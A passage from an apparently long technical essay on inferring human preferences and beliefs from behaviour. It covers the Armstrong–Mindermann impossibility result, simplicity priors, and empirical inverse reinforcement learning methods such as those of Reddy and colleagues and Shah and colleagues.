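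Economists had reached a similar conclusion without questioning anyone's rationality. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), Kőszegi and Rabin imagine someone who always chooses cake over a painful early death, but would be happiest if death were the only option. If people's wellbeing can depend on which options they have, no choice can rule this out. They call the theorem behind the example "mathematically trivial", but conclude that every claim about wellbeing already relies on assumptions that choices can't test, so economists should state and defend these assumptions rather than stop making such claims. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem similarly shows that whatever a learner concludes about someone's values depends on how it ruled out the strange planners, though the theorem doesn't make those planners plausible.

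A third NeurIPS reviewer thought the theorem added little to the earlier one by Everitt and colleagues, and advised Armstrong and Mindermann to emphasise a different result. Theorems of this kind usually matter much less once the learner favours simple explanations, which it can do without knowing anything about people. Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising claim is that favouring simple explanations is not enough to identify people's preferences.

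## Whether a preference for simple explanations helps

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a habit known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this habit doesn't rule out planners that ignore or oppose a person's wishes, because explanations that include such planners, though they look contrived, are among the simplest available.

### Measuring simplicity in bits

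The measure of simplicity here is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. A list of a million alternating zeros and ones has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A list of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list will print it. A learner that favours simplicity can give each explanation an initial weight of 2^−K, where K is its complexity, so each extra bit halves the weight.

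A preference for simple explanations usually makes learning possible despite the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no method of prediction beats any other when we average over all possible worlds. Suppose someone has alternated between two doors for 20 days. If every sequence of 21 choices is equally likely, the first 20 give no evidence about the next. A learner that favours simplicity compares the program "alternate" with the program "alternate for 20 days, then repeat the last door". If the second program takes 15 more bits to write, the learner considers it about 33,000 times less likely.

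The usual defences of simplicity are about prediction. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains that a flexible theory spreads its probability over many possible observations, so it gives less to the ones that occur. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, defend algorithms that look for short hypotheses as a practical basis for learning. Neither defence helps a learner choose how to decompose a person's policy into a planner and a reward, because every pair that fits the policy predicts it perfectly. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) asks whether choosing a hypothesis for its simplicity leads to good decisions, which is what matters for a program that will act on someone's inferred values.

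### Turning any explanation into a degenerate one

Armstrong and Mindermann begin with six basic operations, which they argue any reasonable programming language can express briefly:

- Run a planner on a reward function to get a policy.
- Turn a policy into a planner that ignores the reward and returns that policy.
- Turn a policy into a reward function that gives 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else.
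- Pair a planner with a reward of zero.
- Pair a reward function with the greedy planner.
- Reverse both the planner and the reward. The reversed planner −p responds to any reward R as the original would respond to −R.

A programmer can chain these operations to turn any explanation of a person's behaviour into each of the three degenerate ones (indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy). For example, suppose a program explains someone's choice of door by combining a planner with a love of cake. The programmer can run it to get the policy, turn the policy into a planner that ignores rewards, and pair that planner with a reward of zero. The result explains the same behaviour without attributing any wants to the person. It contains the original program plus a few instructions that carry out these steps.

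A language is *c-reasonable* if neither the reversal nor any of these three chains adds more than *c* bits to the complexity of any explanation. In such a language, all three degenerate explanations are within *c* bits of the simplest explanation that fits the policy (Proposition 7 of the paper). The proof applies the chains to the simplest explanation, whatever it is.

Whether a preference for simple explanations helps depends partly on the language used to write them. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could invent a language in which the character "0" stands for the right explanation and every other explanation is extremely long. Requiring a language to be c-reasonable rules this out, but it assumes nearly everything that Proposition 7 concludes. The important question is therefore whether ordinary languages meet the requirement with a small *c*. They probably do, since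 finding the best action takes a short loop and reversing a reward takes a minus sign.

### Reversing the planner and the reward

By Proposition 8, reversing both the planner and the reward changes the complexity of an explanation by at most *c* bits. The definition of a c-reasonable language limits any increase to *c* bits. The same limit applies to any decrease, because reversing the result restores the original explanation.

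In practice the difference may be close to zero. Many engineers describe a controller as minimising a cost, while others describe the same controller as maximising a reward. A language with a built-in command for finding the largest number might make the cake-lover a few bits simpler than the mirror-image cake-hater. A language with a command for finding the smallest number instead would make the cake-hater simpler, so the advantage would come from the language and not from the person.

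### How much a few bits matter

Each extra bit halves an explanation's weight, so even a small difference of *c* bits can be decisive. Suppose the indifferent explanation is 20 bits longer than the simplest one. If the explanation that people would endorse is the simplest, it is about a million times more likely than the indifferent one. If it is also 20 bits longer than the simplest, the two are equally likely, and if it is 40 bits longer, it is about a million times less likely.

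Even a one-line program can be long by this standard. A line of 25 characters, at 8 bits each, takes 200 bits, which changes the odds by a factor of about 10^60. A NeurIPS reviewer of an earlier draft of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper noted that the constant could be large and asked for upper limits on it, but expected the central claim to survive. The final paper doesn't include these limits.

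In most learning problems, such constants eventually stop mattering. A false theory needs a new exception each time it fails, so its length keeps growing while the constant stays the same. Here the learner already knows the whole policy and every remaining explanation fits it, so observing more of the person's behaviour doesn't change the odds between them.

Proposition 7 therefore leaves open whether simplicity strongly favours the ordinary explanation over the degenerate ones. Proposition 8 poses a harder problem because, even if the ordinary explanation is the simplest of all, its mirror image may be almost as simple. The learner would then be close to undecided between a person's values and their exact opposite.

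Other measures of simplicity don't remove the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting running time as well as length leaves the indifferent explanation near the minimum complexity, because it takes about as long to run as the policy itself. The same holds for the greedy and anti-greedy explanations if the planner can read the reward function's code. Limiting only the planner's complexity favours the greedy explanation, and limiting only the reward's favours the indifferent one. Requiring the two to be about equally complex excludes all three, but a learner could still use one degenerate explanation in some states and another in the rest.

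### Is the ordinary explanation longer than necessary?

Conjecture 9 is that the explanation people would endorse is not close to the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann offer three kinds of evidence for this but can't prove it, partly because nobody has formally defined a reasonable explanation.

The first is that biases take a lot of detail to describe. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, an effect called *anchoring*. A full explanation must include how strong the effect is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and which people are most susceptible. This makes the explanation long, but the conjecture requires the endorsed explanation to be longer than the shortest program that reproduces people's behaviour, and that program must also get their bids right.

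The second is that people disagree about what is rational. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, in which many people's choices between gambles contradict standard decision theory. People disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of survey questions can also change how people describe their own values. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that any explanation of a person's behaviour contains information about whoever judged it reasonable, as well as about that person. The extra information might be small, though, since choosing one of a thousand cultural standards takes only about ten bits.

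The third is that philosophers and economists have looked for a simple rule for getting from behaviour to values and haven't found one. Armstrong and Mindermann call this indicative, not a proof. It is weak evidence that no simple rule exists, because a rule can be short and still be useless in practice. For example, "Try every program in order of length and keep the first that fits" is short, but nobody could carry it out.

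In *Preferences and biases, the information argument* (2021), Armstrong restated the argument that biases and preferences together contain more information than behaviour does, so learning them requires more than behaviour alone. His *Toy model of preference bias and extra information* (2021) describes a chocolate auction. Someone bids €40 for milk chocolate, which the auctioneer calls "sweet", and €30 for dark chocolate, which the auctioneer calls "sour". Each bid rises by €10 if the auctioneer has just mentioned the number 60, and falls by €10 if the number was 0.

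The bidder may prefer milk chocolate, may prefer dark but let the words bias their bids, or may prefer dark but enjoy chocolate more when someone calls it sweet. The numbers may also bias the bidder, or the bidder may enjoy naming prices close to a number they have just heard. Combining the three accounts of taste with the two accounts of the numbers gives six explanations of the same bids, and picking one takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of information.

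This shows that the bids don't determine the explanation, but it doesn't show that the right explanation is longer than the others. An explanation can contain more information than the behaviour without being longer than the shortest program for that behaviour. Critics on LessWrong made this point by comparing the problem with physics. The laws of nature and the initial state of the universe determine what would have happened in other circumstances, so they contain more information than a record of events, but they may still be the shortest way to produce that record. Physics has degenerate explanations too, such as a law that this exact sequence of events happens, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. Similarly, wants and a planner might be the shortest way to produce human behaviour.

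Armstrong replied that a physicist with unlimited data and computing power could predict everything, including the results of experiments nobody performed, and would have nothing left to work out. A learner that could predict everything a person would ever do would still have to decide which of those actions were mistakes. This difference explains why the choice between equivalent explanations matters more for learning values than for physics, but it doesn't show that the ordinary explanation is longer than the others. Whether it is longer depends on how human brains produce behaviour, so Conjecture 9 remains open.

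### Looking inside the brain

Finding the shortest description of the brain, rather than just of the behaviour it produces, may still not show the learner what a person values. Brain recordings would help rule out programs that match the person's choices but work nothing like their brain. But the learner can treat the activity of every neuron as more behaviour to explain. Any program that reproduces all of it can still be put inside a planner that ignores rewards, which adds a few bits to the description.

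Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020) distinguishes three levels of knowledge about an agent. *Black-box* knowledge covers what the agent would do in any circumstances. *White-box* knowledge adds the agent's internal algorithm, and *structured white-box* knowledge adds labels that say which parts of the algorithm are beliefs, preferences or the selection of actions. Armstrong accepts that simplicity is very effective for inferring the algorithm from behaviour, but denies that it can supply the labels.

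Suppose a learner requires only that beliefs and preferences both change in response to observations and influence which actions are selected. It could swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" and still meet this requirement. It could also shrink both parts until they only pass information along, and label the rest of the brain "action selector". This version is simpler because the learner doesn't have to specify the boundaries between the parts, and it is almost the same as the indifferent explanation.

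A critic in the comments on *Learning human preferences* replied that dividing a program into parts often makes it shorter. When two hockey teams switch sides for the second period, someone who has described the teams' goals separately from their skills can change just the goals instead of describing the whole game again. The critic concluded that an artificial learner would have its own reasons to think in terms of goals. Armstrong answered that certain divisions seem simple to people because of their instincts about minds, and that other learners might not find them simple. He thought this was worth investigating empirically.

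The critic is probably right that goals are useful for compressing behaviour, since people use the same skills to pursue many different ends. But finding a part of someone's brain that acts like a goal doesn't show whether they value what it leads them to pursue. Scientists might find a part of a smoker's brain that makes cigarettes attractive, and learn that switching it off would stop the smoking and change nothing else. The smoker may value cigarettes, or the part may be a fault that keeps them from the health they value. Labelling the part "values" assumes the first explanation. A complete diagram of the brain could show how the part works without showing which explanation is right.

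### Reading a goal from a program

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy has proposed ways to measure how strongly a program pursues a goal, and to infer its goal from that. In one version, the learner takes a candidate utility function U and calculates what fraction of random policies would score at least as high on U as the program does. The negative logarithm of this fraction, in bits, measures how good the program is at pursuing U. The learner then subtracts the complexity of U.

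Suppose a program makes 20 yes-or-no choices, so there are about a million possible policies, and that its own policy is the only one that finds the most cake. With invented lengths for the goals, the scores are:

| Candidate goal | Skill at the goal, in bits | Length of the goal, in bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find cake | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Do exactly what this program does | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Nothing has any value | 0 | About 0 | About 0 |
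| Avoid cake | 0 | 8 | −8 |

The measure rules out all the degenerate explanations and the mirror image because it relies on an assumption about the planner, that agents tend to be good at getting what they want. If the learner judges success by the true chances of cake, it will also take the mistaken cake-hater for a cake-lover, because their false belief leads them to cake more often than random choice would.

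People's systematic errors cause another problem. Someone who picks the better option in 90% of a million yes-or-no choices shows about 530,000 bits of skill at a simple goal. But if a program of 100,000 bits can reproduce all their choices, mistakes included, then the goal "behave exactly like this person" scores higher, at 900,000 bits. An earlier definition of Kosoy's avoids this by comparing the length of the goal with the length of the shortest program that does equally well at it. The contrived goal is about as long as the person's own program, so it gains no advantage.

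But comparing lengths can underrate real agents because, as a reader of Kosoy's *The learning theoretic agenda* (2023) pointed out, a program that searches for the best plan can be very short and still pursue its goal powerfully. Kosoy agreed, and expects the version that ignores running time to be only a toy model. Another reader showed that a conjecture about when behaviour determines a unique utility function was false as stated, because one can change the utility of whatever follows an action the agent never takes. Kosoy accepted this and suggested repairs.

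### Why people agree about each other's motives

People often agree about what others want. The theorems apply to people as well as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they didn't learn from observation. In *Is my result wrong*, Armstrong suggests that people have similar mental machinery for empathy and for predicting each other, though it varies somewhat between people and cultures. This machinery lets people infer preferences from behaviour, which a machine without it can't do. *Figuring out what Alice wants* therefore calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice".

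This account fits the cultural differences that support Conjecture 9 only if people partly agree. They must agree enough to suggest that they share assumptions, but disagree enough to show that behaviour doesn't dictate those assumptions. People may also learn some of the assumptions from each other. For example, a child whose parent says "she's crying because she wanted to win" gets a label for what they both see.

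Shared beliefs about which reward functions are likely, and about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, are normative assumptions, like the assumption about the spelling-bee contestant's shame. *Learning human preferences* gives as examples the assumptions that preferences change more slowly than beliefs and that red faces and shouting indicate anger. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that people's values have a rational structure, which lets a learner infer some values from others. If a learner already understands human concepts, a short instruction might be enough to convey such assumptions. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests telling it to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true.

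The poker example in Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix shows what such an assumption adds. The code for the Alice who wants to lose to Bob contains a variable named "P_win", which is low when Bob seems confident. This Alice calls when "P_win" is below 0.5.

If we rename the variable to "chance that Bob has the better hand", the same code describes an Alice who wants money and thinks that confident players are bluffing. To tell which Alice the code describes, the learner needs an assumption about what the variable represents.

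## Assuming that people's beliefs are accurate, or measuring them

The easiest way to assign beliefs to a person is to assume that their beliefs are accurate, which economists call *rational expectations*. The learner records how often each outcome followed each action in each state, treats those frequencies as the person's beliefs, and solves for the rewards. In the world with 10 states and 3 actions, this supplies all 270 numbers in the believed dynamics without using the person's choices. The choices then have to determine only the rewards, which they can do if the learner knows the discount factor and has an anchor action in each state.

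Rawat and Rust point out that many newer programs implicitly make the same assumption. These "model-free" programs learn directly from records of a state, an action and the next state, without estimating the dynamics. They therefore use what happened in place of what the person expected.

### When beliefs are likely to be accurate

The assumption is most plausible when people have had many chances to see what their actions do. A driver on a familiar road knows where a left turn leads. Rawat and Rust describe a program that inferred drivers' preferences between routes from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%. But drivers could still be wrong about traffic. If they overestimate how often a road is jammed, a learner that assumes their beliefs are accurate will conclude that they dislike the road for some other reason.

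People can also learn from others who faced the same decision earlier. An, Hu and Xiao (2018), in *Dynamic Decisions under Subjective Expectations*, describe how this can fail. Conditions may have changed, or people may see only part of what happened to their predecessors. The outcome may also depend on private reasons for the choice. Suppose most people who study music have a talent for it, and that talent also raises their earnings. Someone without the talent who looks at musicians' earnings will overestimate what they would earn by studying music.

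In research that An and colleagues cite, people's estimates of their own chances of survival differed substantially from official statistics. These errors led young people to save 30% too little and retirees to spend their savings 15% too slowly. *A parsimonious model of subjective life expectancy* (2013) reports that surveyed beliefs about survival also differ from what people would believe if they had learned rationally from evidence. So a learner can't fix the assumption that beliefs are accurate just by allowing for people's limited experience.

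### How a false belief becomes a preference

Different combinations of rewards and beliefs can explain the same choices, so a learner can fit someone's choices even if it wrongly assumes they know the true dynamics. It does this by adding to each action's reward the amount by which the person overestimates the discounted value of what follows. The learner therefore mistakes overconfidence about an action's consequences for enjoyment of the action, and pessimism for dislike.

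For example, a student thinks that a course will give them a 70% chance of a job, when the real chance is 40%. They are right about their chances without the course. Having the job is worth 10 more to them than not having it, and the discount factor is 0.9. The learner adds 0.9 × 0.3 × 10 = 2.7 to its estimate of how much the student enjoys the course. If the student dislikes the course, with a reward of −2, the learner estimates a reward of 0.7, so it wrongly infers that they like it.

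The learner's model still fits the student's choices perfectly, so the learner needs another assumption to detect the false belief. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes research on competing firms. The researchers assumed that some conditions affect one firm's profits directly but not its rival's, and they found significant evidence that Burger King's beliefs were biased. When they treated those beliefs as accurate, competition seemed to matter much less than it did.

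### Letting actions inform the dynamics

Even if a demonstrator's beliefs are accurate, the learner may not have enough data to find out what they are. Experts mostly go where they want to be, so their records contain little about what happens elsewhere. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, proposed using the expert's choices to fill the gaps. Their program adjusts the reward, the believed dynamics and the true dynamics to maximise the total, over all recorded steps, of

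log π(a | s) + log T(s′ | s, a)

The first term is high when the reward and the beliefs explain the expert's action. The second is high when the true dynamics explain what happened next. If nothing connects the believed dynamics to the true ones, the two terms can be fitted separately, and the recorded outcomes provide no information about beliefs. In their experiments, Herman and colleagues connected the two dynamics by assuming that the expert knew the true ones. An expert's detour around a forest is then evidence about how hard the forest is to move through, even if the expert never entered it.

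Herman and colleagues tested the program on a grid made from a satellite image, where a simulated expert travelled to a goal. On open ground, a move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went to one side. In the forest, only 30% of moves succeeded. The expert liked pale cells, such as roads, and the goal. The program estimated the weights of these two features and 45 numbers describing the dynamics. It recovered the dynamics more accurately than programs that first estimated them from the recorded moves alone, and it needed far fewer demonstrations to predict the expert's behaviour well. It also did better when they transferred what it had learned to a second satellite image.

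The general trade-off between rewards and beliefs didn't prevent this, because the program had little to estimate. The reward had only two unknown weights, every forest cell shared the same dynamics, and the expert's beliefs were true by construction. The experiments therefore don't show that the program could recover a false belief. Herman and colleagues left cases where the expert's beliefs differ from the truth for future work.

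### A dial for how accurate beliefs are

Wei and colleagues replaced the assumption of accurate beliefs with a preference for them. Their program looks for the reward and believed dynamics that maximise the average, over recorded steps, of

log π(a | s) + λ log B(s′ | s, a)

The second term is high when the demonstrator's believed dynamics would have predicted what actually happened. The number λ represents how accurate the researcher thinks the demonstrator's beliefs are. At λ = 0, the program uses only the demonstrator's actions as evidence.

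To see what λ does, add up log π(a | s) along one of the demonstrator's paths, discounting later steps. Under the softmax rule, each logarithm is an action value minus a state value, and most of the terms cancel. What remains is

Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) − V(s₀) + Σ γᵗ⁺¹ [E_B V(s′) − V(sₜ₊₁)]

where E_B V(s′) is the value the demonstrator expects the next state to have. The first part is the reward the demonstrator collects, the second is what they expected to collect from the start, and the third is their optimism about each step. The first and third parts are the high rewards and false optimism that the program can't tell apart without the λ term.

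A large λ forces the optimism close to zero along the demonstrator's paths, because the beliefs must predict the recorded outcomes there. The program then pushes the collected reward up and V(s₀) down. It has no records of actions that the demonstrator never took, so it can lower V(s₀) by assigning them bad outcomes. A policy planned with these dynamics avoids those actions. Wei and colleagues call this planning against the worst-case dynamics, and it protects the program from relying on optimistic predictions where it has no data.

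They illustrated the effect on a grid of 25 cells, using 100 paths that an expert took from one corner to the opposite one. With λ = 0.001, the program's model of the grid included diagonal moves that the grid doesn't allow, most of them towards the goal. The program also spread the reward over distant cells. The true reward puts a weight of 1 on the goal. The program put 0.21 there with λ = 0.001, 0.43 with λ = 0.5 and 0.41 with λ = 10.

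Wei and colleagues then tried two versions of the method on MuJoCo, a simulator of moving bodies, using three simulated robots and three sets of recorded movements for each. The programs also had ten expert demonstrations. The programs outperformed the earlier methods in six of the nine settings and came very close to the best in two. In the ninth, few of the recorded movements resembled the expert's, and planning for the worst case may have made the programs too cautious.

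These scores measure how well the programs controlled the robots, not whether they had worked out what the demonstrator believed. Replacing a demonstrator's false beliefs with true ones could raise a program's score. Wei and colleagues left biased demonstrators to future research. Rawat and Rust's August 2026 survey still found relatively little work on whether people's poor choices come from irrational beliefs or from an inability to optimise.

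The λ term may also require little compromise between explaining a person's choices and assuming accurate beliefs. Any beliefs can fit the choices under some reward, so with a flexible enough reward and unlimited data, the first term can be equally high for all beliefs. The second term then determines the result, however small λ is. In the doors example, any λ above zero leads the program to pick the true chances, 0.9 and 0.4, and conclude that the cake-hater likes cake. The size of λ matters when data are limited, when the program stops before reaching the exact optimum, or when the reward is too restricted for accurate beliefs to explain the choices.

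### Inferring beliefs from choices that change over time

An and colleagues proved that choices can sometimes reveal both rewards and false beliefs, if the choices change over time while the rewards and beliefs stay the same. This can happen as a deadline approaches. A small example in Liu and Lin (2026), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice with Backward Autoregressions*, shows how the method works. A firm decides at each date whether to repair a machine:

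| Chance of a repair | Date 1 | Date 2 | Date 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine in good condition | 25.15% | 27.19% | 33.63% |
| Worn machine | 57.67% | 60.23% | 67.26% |

A repair costs the same at every date, so comparing two dates for a machine in the same condition removes the immediate rewards. The firm must be repairing more often because the future value of a good machine has changed, perhaps because the firm will soon have to hand it over. The choice frequencies also show how that value changes from one date to the next. Combining the two comparisons gives

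z₁ = γ [d(h₂ − h₃) + ρz₂]

Here z₁ is the log-odds of a repair at date 1 minus the log-odds at date 2, and z₂ is the same difference for dates 2 and 3. At each date, *h* is the log of the probability that the firm leaves a good machine alone, minus the log of that probability for a worn machine. From the table, for a good machine, z₁ is −0.106, z₂ is −0.305 and h₂ − h₃ is −0.102.

The other quantities are the firm's patience, γ, and two of its beliefs. The firm thinks that a repair changes the machine's chance of being worn at the next date by *d*, and that without a repair, this chance is higher by ρ for a worn machine than for a good one. If the learner knows that γ = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, it can solve for *d* and get −0.2, which means the firm thinks a repair lowers the chance of wear by 20 percentage points. The calculation doesn't use the actual effect of repairs, so it would recover the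 firm's belief even if that belief were wrong.

To apply the method in general, the learner needs several things:

- The rewards and beliefs must not change during the period.
- The learner must know the distribution of the noise in the choices and, usually, the discount factor.
- It must already know what the person expects after at least one action in one state.
- The choices must vary enough over time.
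- To recover the rewards as well, it needs an anchor action.

With *J* states, the learner needs 2*J* consecutive periods, or *J* + 1 if it already knows what the person expects after one of the actions in every state. For 10 states, that means 20 or 11 periods. If the choices don't change over time, An and colleagues instead use an extra variable that people predict correctly. This variable must change independently of the other states and affect the reward linearly.

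In simulations where people had false beliefs, assuming accurate beliefs put three estimated rewards off by 27%, 40% and 22%, and the errors persisted as the sample grew from 300 people to 2,500. An and colleagues' method estimated the rewards well but the beliefs less precisely. In one set of simulations with 2,500 people, the standard error of one believed probability was still 0.37.

They also applied the method to a long-running US household survey, to study whether women between 39 and 60 work. They divided household income into low, medium and high, and assumed that high-income households with a working wife predict their income correctly. Medium-income households with a working wife appeared to believe they had a 56% chance of staying at a medium income, when the real chance was 92%. High-income households appeared to believe they had a 45% chance of falling to a low income if the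 wife didn't work, when the real chance was 0.7%.

Households are unlikely to have been so wrong about their own incomes. The model assumes that the reward for working depends only on income and stays the same for two decades. If women's desire to work changes with age, for example because of their health, the method will attribute the resulting change in their choices to beliefs. Beliefs also had little effect on some of the choices in this model. Accurate beliefs would raise a low-income woman's chance of working at 55 only from 45.9% to 47.5%, so a small error in the model of her preferences could produce a large error in her estimated beliefs.

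### Beliefs and patience

Liu and Lin instead assume that the firm knows how well repairs work, and use the same equation to solve for its discount factor, which is 0.8. Three dates aren't enough to find both the discount factor and what the firm believes about repairs. A firm with a discount factor of 0.75 that thinks a repair lowers the chance of wear by only 11 percentage points could make exactly the same choices. According to An and colleagues' results, four dates can be enough for this machine if the learner knows what the firm expects to happen if it leaves the machine alone. If the choices were the same at every date, any discount factor would fit.

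Economists have also looked for evidence of patience in pairs of situations that offer the same immediate reward but different futures. If people choose differently in the two situations, the difference should show how much they care about the future. *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2020) turns this idea into an equation in which the discount factor is the only unknown. It proves that the equation has finitely many solutions, but it may have more than one.

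For example, suppose an option brings a gain of 1 next year and a loss of 1 the year after. Its present value is γ − γ², which is 0.24 whether γ is 0.4 or 0.6. An impatient person cares little about either the gain or the loss, and for a very patient person the two nearly cancel out, so two different degrees of patience can make the option equally attractive.

According to Rawat and Rust, Abbring and Daljord's result requires rational expectations. Someone who doubts that a benefit will arrive can look just like someone who is too impatient to wait for it.

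### Asking people what they believe

To address this problem, Manski recommended that economists ask people what they expect and use the answers together with their choices. Suppose the person at the doors says that the chance of cake is 0.4 on the left and 0.9 on the right. If they mean it, (0.4 − 0.9)*u* = 1, so *u* is −2, and the learner can tell that the person is the cake-hater without assuming that they are right about the doors.

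Researchers have used such answers to study real decisions. An and colleagues describe a study of saving that used people's expectations about when they would retire, how long they would live and how the state pension system would change. *Subjective Expectations* combines people's stated chances of survival with their decisions about smoking, because the choice to smoke doesn't show whether a smoker values cigarettes more than extra years of life or doesn't expect to lose those years. The study also compares the stated chances with the real ones, which tests rational expectations.

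A survey can cover only some of the beliefs a model needs. Describing someone's beliefs about a world with 10 states and 3 actions would take 270 answers. Researchers also can't question the people in old records, which is one reason An and colleagues tried to do without surveys.

A deeper problem is that people may not act on the beliefs they report. Suppose someone says that the chances of cake are 0.9 and 0.4, because they have read the figures, but chooses doors as if the chances were 0.6 and 0.4. A learner that uses the reported chances calculates that cake is worth 2 to them, when it is really worth 5. The college tennis players who named more aggressive targets than their serves suggested may have had such a gap, or they may simply have missed.

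Researchers can check whether stated beliefs drive choices only if they collect both from the same people and know what those people want. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) analyses experiments in which people judged which of two cages a sample came from. In some, people only chose a cage, so the researchers had to infer their beliefs using a model of how people choose. In others, people stated probabilities but made no choice.

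Stated beliefs can also depend on what people want. Someone who enjoys smoking has a reason to tell themselves, and an interviewer, that it won't do them much harm. If smokers rate the risks lower than non-smokers do, their beliefs may have led them to smoke, or their smoking may have shaped what they say. In the second case, a learner that takes the answers at face value will attribute too much of the smoking to beliefs and too little to enjoyment.

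## Learning a person's beliefs and biases from known goals or models of reasoning

A learner can infer people's beliefs without asking them by watching them pursue a goal it already knows. It can then use those beliefs to infer what else they value. Suppose prizes worth 2 to everyone are hidden behind the two doors. The mistaken cake-hater goes left only 27% of the time, so they must think a prize is 50 percentage points more likely on the right. Cake then replaces the prizes, and they go left 73% of the time. If they expect cake to be where they expected the prizes, then −0.5*u* = 1, where *u* is the value of cake to them, so *u* = −2.

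This works only if the person's belief about prizes carries over to cake. Someone who thinks the cook favours the left door as strongly as the prize-giver favoured the right would also go left 73% of the time, but would value cake at 2.

### Fitting one set of beliefs to several tasks

Reddy and colleagues developed this approach for tasks with many steps. Their algorithm, *inverse soft Q-learning*, uses records of what a person did in several tasks with known rewards. It looks for a single set of believed dynamics that applies to every task, and a separate set of action values Qᵢ for each task *i*. It chooses them to minimise

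−Σ log πᵢ(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ δᵢ(s, a)²

The first sum is over the recorded choices and is small when the action values explain them. The error δᵢ measures how far Qᵢ is from satisfying the soft Bellman equation under the believed dynamics. The second sum therefore penalises action values that the known rewards and the believed dynamics couldn't have produced, and ρ sets the size of the penalty.

With only one task, the answer can be useless. Suppose someone is trying to reach the top corner of a grid. The algorithm can explain any button they press by supposing they think it takes them straight to the corner. Reddy and colleagues propose two remedies:

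- *Use several tasks.* If the target is sometimes in another corner, the same beliefs have to explain the person's choices there too. Nobody can be certain that one button, pressed in the same square, leads to both corners.
- *Restrict what the person can believe.* The algorithm can assume that each button has an effect that some button really has in that square. The person may then think "left" moves them down, but not that it carries them across the grid.

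They first tested the method on simulated people who had mixed up the four direction buttons on a 7-by-7 grid. The inferred beliefs became more accurate with more tasks. Restricting the possible beliefs helped when the person made the same mix-up everywhere, but had varying effects when the mix-up changed from square to square. In another simulation, the person kept overshooting the target because they thought the arrow keys set an object's speed, when the keys set its acceleration. The algorithm correctly inferred that this person was ignoring inertia.

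Reddy and colleagues then used the inferred beliefs to learn unknown rewards. A standard program that assumed people knew what the buttons did failed to learn the rewards of people who had mixed them up. Given the inferred beliefs, the same program learned those rewards accurately. A variant of Herman and colleagues' method, which estimated rewards and beliefs together, did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. Inverse soft Q-learning can also run without known rewards, but Reddy and colleagues found that this "usually makes learning the correct internal dynamics too difficult". We would expect this from the trade-off between rewards and beliefs.

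### Twelve people landing a spacecraft

Reddy and colleagues also tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The flags could be in nine places, each a separate task. The algorithm searched for the mixture of 100 random settings of the game's physics that best explained the players' choices. The result suggested that they were playing as if the game ran more slowly than it did. This fits their crashes, in which they seemed to underestimate gravity.

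A program then used these beliefs to help. Each time a player pressed a button, it worked out where the player expected the craft to go, and took whichever action would really send it there. Each person played 45 rounds with this help and 45 without. Players landed successfully more often with help and crashed less often, and both differences were far too large to put down to chance (F(1, 11) = 109.58 and 126.33). They also rated their experience on a scale from 1 to 7:

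| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per minute | 18 | 84 |
| "I didn't crash" | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| "I landed between the flags" | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| "My intended actions were carried out" | 2.75 | 5.25 |

The study shows that the inferred beliefs were useful, but it doesn't show that the players held them. The help reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which would also benefit a player who understood the physics perfectly but had slow reactions. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the real dynamics but find them too complicated to plan with, so they use a simpler version. Whether players hold the inferred beliefs makes little difference if a program only has to land the craft, but it matters to a teacher deciding whether to explain gravity or give the player more practice.

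As in the tennis study, the inferred beliefs depend on what the players wanted. The algorithm assumed that they disliked speed and tilt by particular amounts, so it might mistake a player who enjoyed flying fast for one who thought the game was slow.

### Learning the whole planner

A person's mistakes may come from how they plan rather than what they believe. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to act as the planner. Once the network has learned how someone plans, the learner can hold it fixed and adjust the reward until the network's policy matches the person's.

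Shah and colleagues tried two ways to work around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The first learned the planner from 7,000 examples with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. The second, which had no known rewards, started with a network trained to copy a perfect planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour. The second method amounts to assuming that people are close to rational.

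The people were simulated and moved around random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares had rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, some looked only a few steps ahead, some overestimated the chance that their moves would succeed, and some underestimated it. Others discounted the future in a way that made nearby rewards tempting. Of these, *naive* planners didn't foresee their own temptation, while *sophisticated* planners did and took detours to avoid it. Each of the six types also had a version that made noisy choices.

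To score a method, Shah and colleagues planned perfectly for the rewards it had inferred, and measured how much of the best possible true reward this achieved. The table compares the two learned planners with an exact planning algorithm that treated everyone as close to optimal:

| Simulated person | Exact planner | Learned from known rewards | Learned from a rational start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 98% | 87% | 89% |
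| Overconfident | 98% | 82% | 87% |
| Naive about temptation | 96% | 91% | 88% |
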